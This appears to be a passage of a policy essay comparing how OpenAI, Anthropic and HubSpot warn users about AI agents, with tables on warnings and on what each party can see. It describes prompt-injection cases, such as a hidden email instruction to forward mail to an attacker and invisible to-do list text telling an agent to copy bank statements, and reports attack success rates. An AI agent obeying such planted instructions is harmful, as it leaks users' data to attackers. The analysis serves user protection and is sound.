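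The University of Sydney's *OpenAI Atlas browser comes with safety risks* (2025) accused OpenAI of using "glossy marketing" that masked the dangers and of shifting the burden of safety onto consumers. This is somewhat harsh as a description of the whole product, because Atlas had a mode that kept the agent out of the user's accounts and another that required the user to watch it on sensitive sites. But consumers who saw only the marketing would have had little reason to look for either mode.

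For *Enterprise pros examine how ChatGPT's agent mode prompts can go awry* (2025), IT Brew asked OpenAI how companies could stop agents from accidentally exposing data. OpenAI declined an interview and pointed to its Help Center, where it advised people to turn off connections they didn't need and to avoid open-ended requests about their email.

### What Anthropic tells users of its browser agent

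Claude in Chrome operates websites from inside the user's own browser. Most of Anthropic's launch page, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, is about prompt injection, the product's main danger. In the page's example, a user asks Claude to draft replies to emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to an attacker.

Anthropic's help article *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives another example, in which a to-do list contains invisible instructions for Claude to copy the user's bank statements into a shared document. "The risk is not zero," Anthropic adds. The company also strongly advises against using the agent for some work, including managing investments, processing medical information and handling legal documents.

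Anthropic has published such warnings from the start. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited the company for devoting most of its first announcement and support article to security risks. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed".

Anthropic also publishes how often attacks succeed, partly, it says, to help its customers make informed decisions. On its current test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without additional safeguards and never with them. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.3% of the time with the safeguards, and Anthropic considered all of those cases low in severity.

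On an older test with weaker attacks, none succeeded against Opus 5, even without the additional safeguards. The same model can therefore score 0% or 3.8% depending on the strength of the attacks. In the help article, Anthropic reports a figure below 0.08% for an earlier model on a different internal test. These numbers help track Anthropic's progress, but a user can't treat any of them as the chance of losing data in a week of browsing.

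Some of the safety advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's marketing. On the launch page, Anthropic recommends Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards and suppliers' websites, where the agent works through the user's existing logins. In the help article, it advises against using the agent with work accounts that contain sensitive company data, and suggests a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. Many internal dashboards contain such data, so an employee who had read only the launch page could go against the help article's advice without knowing it.

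Anthropic also recommends reviewing Claude's proposed actions before approving them. But automatic approval is the default in the browser's side panel, so users who don't change the settings will rarely see a proposal to review.

### Responsibility in the terms of service

Every user formally accepts the terms of service, but few are likely to read them. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, OpenAI added a section on Dots, its always-on agents, to its *Service terms* (2026) on 30 September 2026. Under these terms, users are responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf, and must set suitable limits, review actions and communications, and report payment errors to their bank or payment provider. Anthropic similarly tells people in a help article that they "remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude".

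It is reasonable to make users responsible for the access they give an agent. But OpenAI also requires oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", and users can't judge what is appropriate without knowing how the agent tends to fail, which the terms don't explain. Having to review an always-on agent's actions also reduces the benefit of using one.

In its terms for connected apps, OpenAI goes further and tells people not to enable an app unless they trust it and have reviewed the app's terms and privacy policy. Someone who connected six apps would have to read twelve documents to comply. On the launch page for ChatGPT Work, OpenAI encourages people to connect email, calendars, file storage, team chat and other tools.

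### The texts compared

The table below compares these texts with the five conditions of an adequate warning. None of the texts reports testing whether readers understood it, so the column on understanding covers only how clear the wording is. The last column lists protections built into the product.

| Text | Does it reach the person at risk? | Does it name a specific harm? | Does it come in time? | Is the wording clear? | What protection comes with the product? |
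|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch page for ChatGPT Work | People who read the announcement | Only "unauthorized sharing" | Before first use | Yes | Approval of important actions |
| Full-access setting, described by TechFinitive | Anyone who opens the setting | "data loss, leaks or unexpected behaviour" | Just before the risk begins | Yes, but without an example | Full access is off by default |
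| OpenAI's cloud browser article | People who look it up | Names types of risk but not their effects | Before a task, if they read it | Partly, as it leaves "prompt injection" unexplained | Confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse |
| OpenAI's terms for Dots | Everyone accepts them, but few may read them | Only payment errors | Before first use | Partly, as "appropriate" oversight is vague | None in the terms |
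| Anthropic's launch page for Claude in Chrome | People who read the announcement | Emails forwarded to an attacker | Before first use | Yes, with an example | A classifier checks each action |
| Anthropic's help article | People who look it up | Stolen bank statements | Before a task, if they read it | Yes, with an example | Some blocked sites, and permission for financial ones |

Users have to seek out most of the detailed warnings. The main exception is the full-access setting, which people can't easily turn on without coming across the warning. Anthropic's launch page also warns users clearly, but someone whose employer installed the extension may never have seen it.

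Other people affected by the agent's actions are unlikely to see any of these texts. The companies can't contact most of those people, so protecting them depends on the user and the product's design.

The warnings also focus on attackers. In the file-damage reports, however, the model's own mistakes caused damage much more often than planted text did. Browser agents read more text from strangers than coding agents do, so their developers have good reason to discuss prompt injection first. But an agent can also book the wrong date or email the wrong client without anyone attacking it. Anthropic covers this in one line, advising users to write specific requests so that Claude doesn't do something unintended. Neither company states on its pages how often its agent makes such ordinary mistakes.

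### What each party can see in HubSpot's agents

Many people use agents whose sellers did not build the underlying model, and information can get lost between the companies involved. HubSpot's Breeze is an example. At the end of 2025, it ran only on OpenAI's models, and the platform selected the model automatically. Business customers set up agents by filling in a template, without writing code.

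A retailer might use such a platform to run its refund agent. If two customers have the same name, the agent could refund the wrong one, and no single party would be well placed to notice the mistake, explain it and warn others.

| Party | What it can know | What it cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, which supplies the model | How the model performs in OpenAI's tests | What this retailer considers a correct refund |
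| HubSpot, which supplies the platform | Which tools the agent can use and what protections surround the model | Every situation in which businesses will use their agents |
| The retailer, which sets up the agent | Its own customers, returns policy and instructions | How the model behaves internally and how agents have failed at other businesses |
| The customer who is owed the refund | That the money has not arrived | Whether an agent made the decision, unless the retailer discloses it |

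The customer would probably discover the mistake first, but may blame the bank or a careless employee. The retailer can correct the refund and change the agent's instructions, but it can't tell whether the same thing has happened at other shops. HubSpot is in the best position to collect such cases and warn all the businesses it serves, provided those businesses report them.

Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's public safety information focused on security and compliance. An outside company, PacketLabs, had run a penetration test, in which it tried to break into the system, but HubSpot had not published the method or results. HubSpot also listed SOC 2 and compliance with European privacy and American health-data laws.

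In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor assesses a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The auditor might check that only authorised staff can open customer records. The report can also cover controls meant to ensure that a system processes data accurately, but it does not measure how often an AI agent chooses the right customer.

The mistaken refund could pass all these checks. The agent had permission to use both customers' records, nobody broke in, and no data left the company. These assurances are valuable to a retailer worried about hackers, but a buyer could easily mistake them for evidence that the agent does its work correctly.

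HubSpot's Breeze limited agents through tool permissions and user roles, had a protective layer around the model, and required approval for actions by default. But the retailer could turn approval off, and the limits restricted what the agent could use without checking whether it had understood the request. The retailer would have had to add its own check for customers with the same name.

This division of labour is common. In the Index, seven of the 13 company workflow products let customers set up safeguards but had no documented containment, such as running the agent in a closed-off environment. These platforms also generally left it to the business to tell people they were dealing with an AI. A large bank may have specialists to handle this, but a small shop may not know which safeguards it needs.

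### What employers pass on

Employers face the same problem when they give agents to their staff. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents built inside a company's ChatGPT workspace need human approval by default before they change anything, but that the builder can alter this. If the builder removes that step, a colleague who later uses the agent may still assume that it will ask first.

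OpenAI also lets employers show staff a notice with their own AI policy, which appears every 30 days and whenever the employer updates it. This is a good way of reaching people, and an employer can be much more specific than OpenAI, for instance by telling staff to keep the agent out of the payroll folder. But the employer has to know enough about agents to write something more useful than "use AI responsibly".

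Some organisations add their own controls. *ChatGPT Work*, a support article from Chico State university in California, explains how the agent differs from ordinary chat and how to request access. Having to request access gives people a reason to read about the agent before they use it.

Employers can now see more of what agents do. OpenAI's compliance logs for the retired ChatGPT agent included conversations but not individual actions, so an employer could read a request to tidy a file but not see which files the agent had opened. OpenAI says the equivalent service for ChatGPT Work also covers actions. That should make it easier to investigate failures and warn other staff.

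### Candid documents and safer defaults

The leading developers publish more than most companies that sell agents. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent covered risks including jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules), false statements, unfairness, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Anthropic publishes how often attacks succeed, even when some do. Researchers and rival companies can use this material to question developers' claims, which benefits even users who never read it.

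But system cards concentrate on misuse and severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. These risks deserve attention, but the cards are little help to someone who wants to know how often an agent will put the wrong figure in a spreadsheet. The companies could publish simpler information about common tasks, such as how often the agent completed them correctly and what it most often got wrong.

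A safe default can protect users better than any of these documents, because it also protects people who haven't read them. TechFinitive reports that OpenAI acknowledged Codex had deleted files from some Macs. Codex was trying to define a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder instead. According to OpenAI, this happened only on computers where someone had turned on full access. If that is right, the default setting protected everyone else, whether or not they knew such a mistake was possible.

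The secure sign-in form in ChatGPT's cloud browser works in a similar way. OpenAI advises people never to paste passwords into a conversation, and the form makes this unnecessary by sending the password directly to the remote browser, so the model never receives it. Anthropic likewise advises users to keep Claude in Chrome away from their investments, but it also blocks the tool from some kinds of website and forbids it to trade shares.

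However, companies and users can both weaken a default. Anthropic has made automatic approval the normal setting for its browser agent. TechFinitive's reviewer found that ChatGPT Work's cautious mode asked for permission "to an almost irritating level", which gives people a reason to choose full access. If OpenAI's warning about data loss was already on the settings screen when Codex deleted those home folders, the people who lost their files had turned on full access despite the warning.
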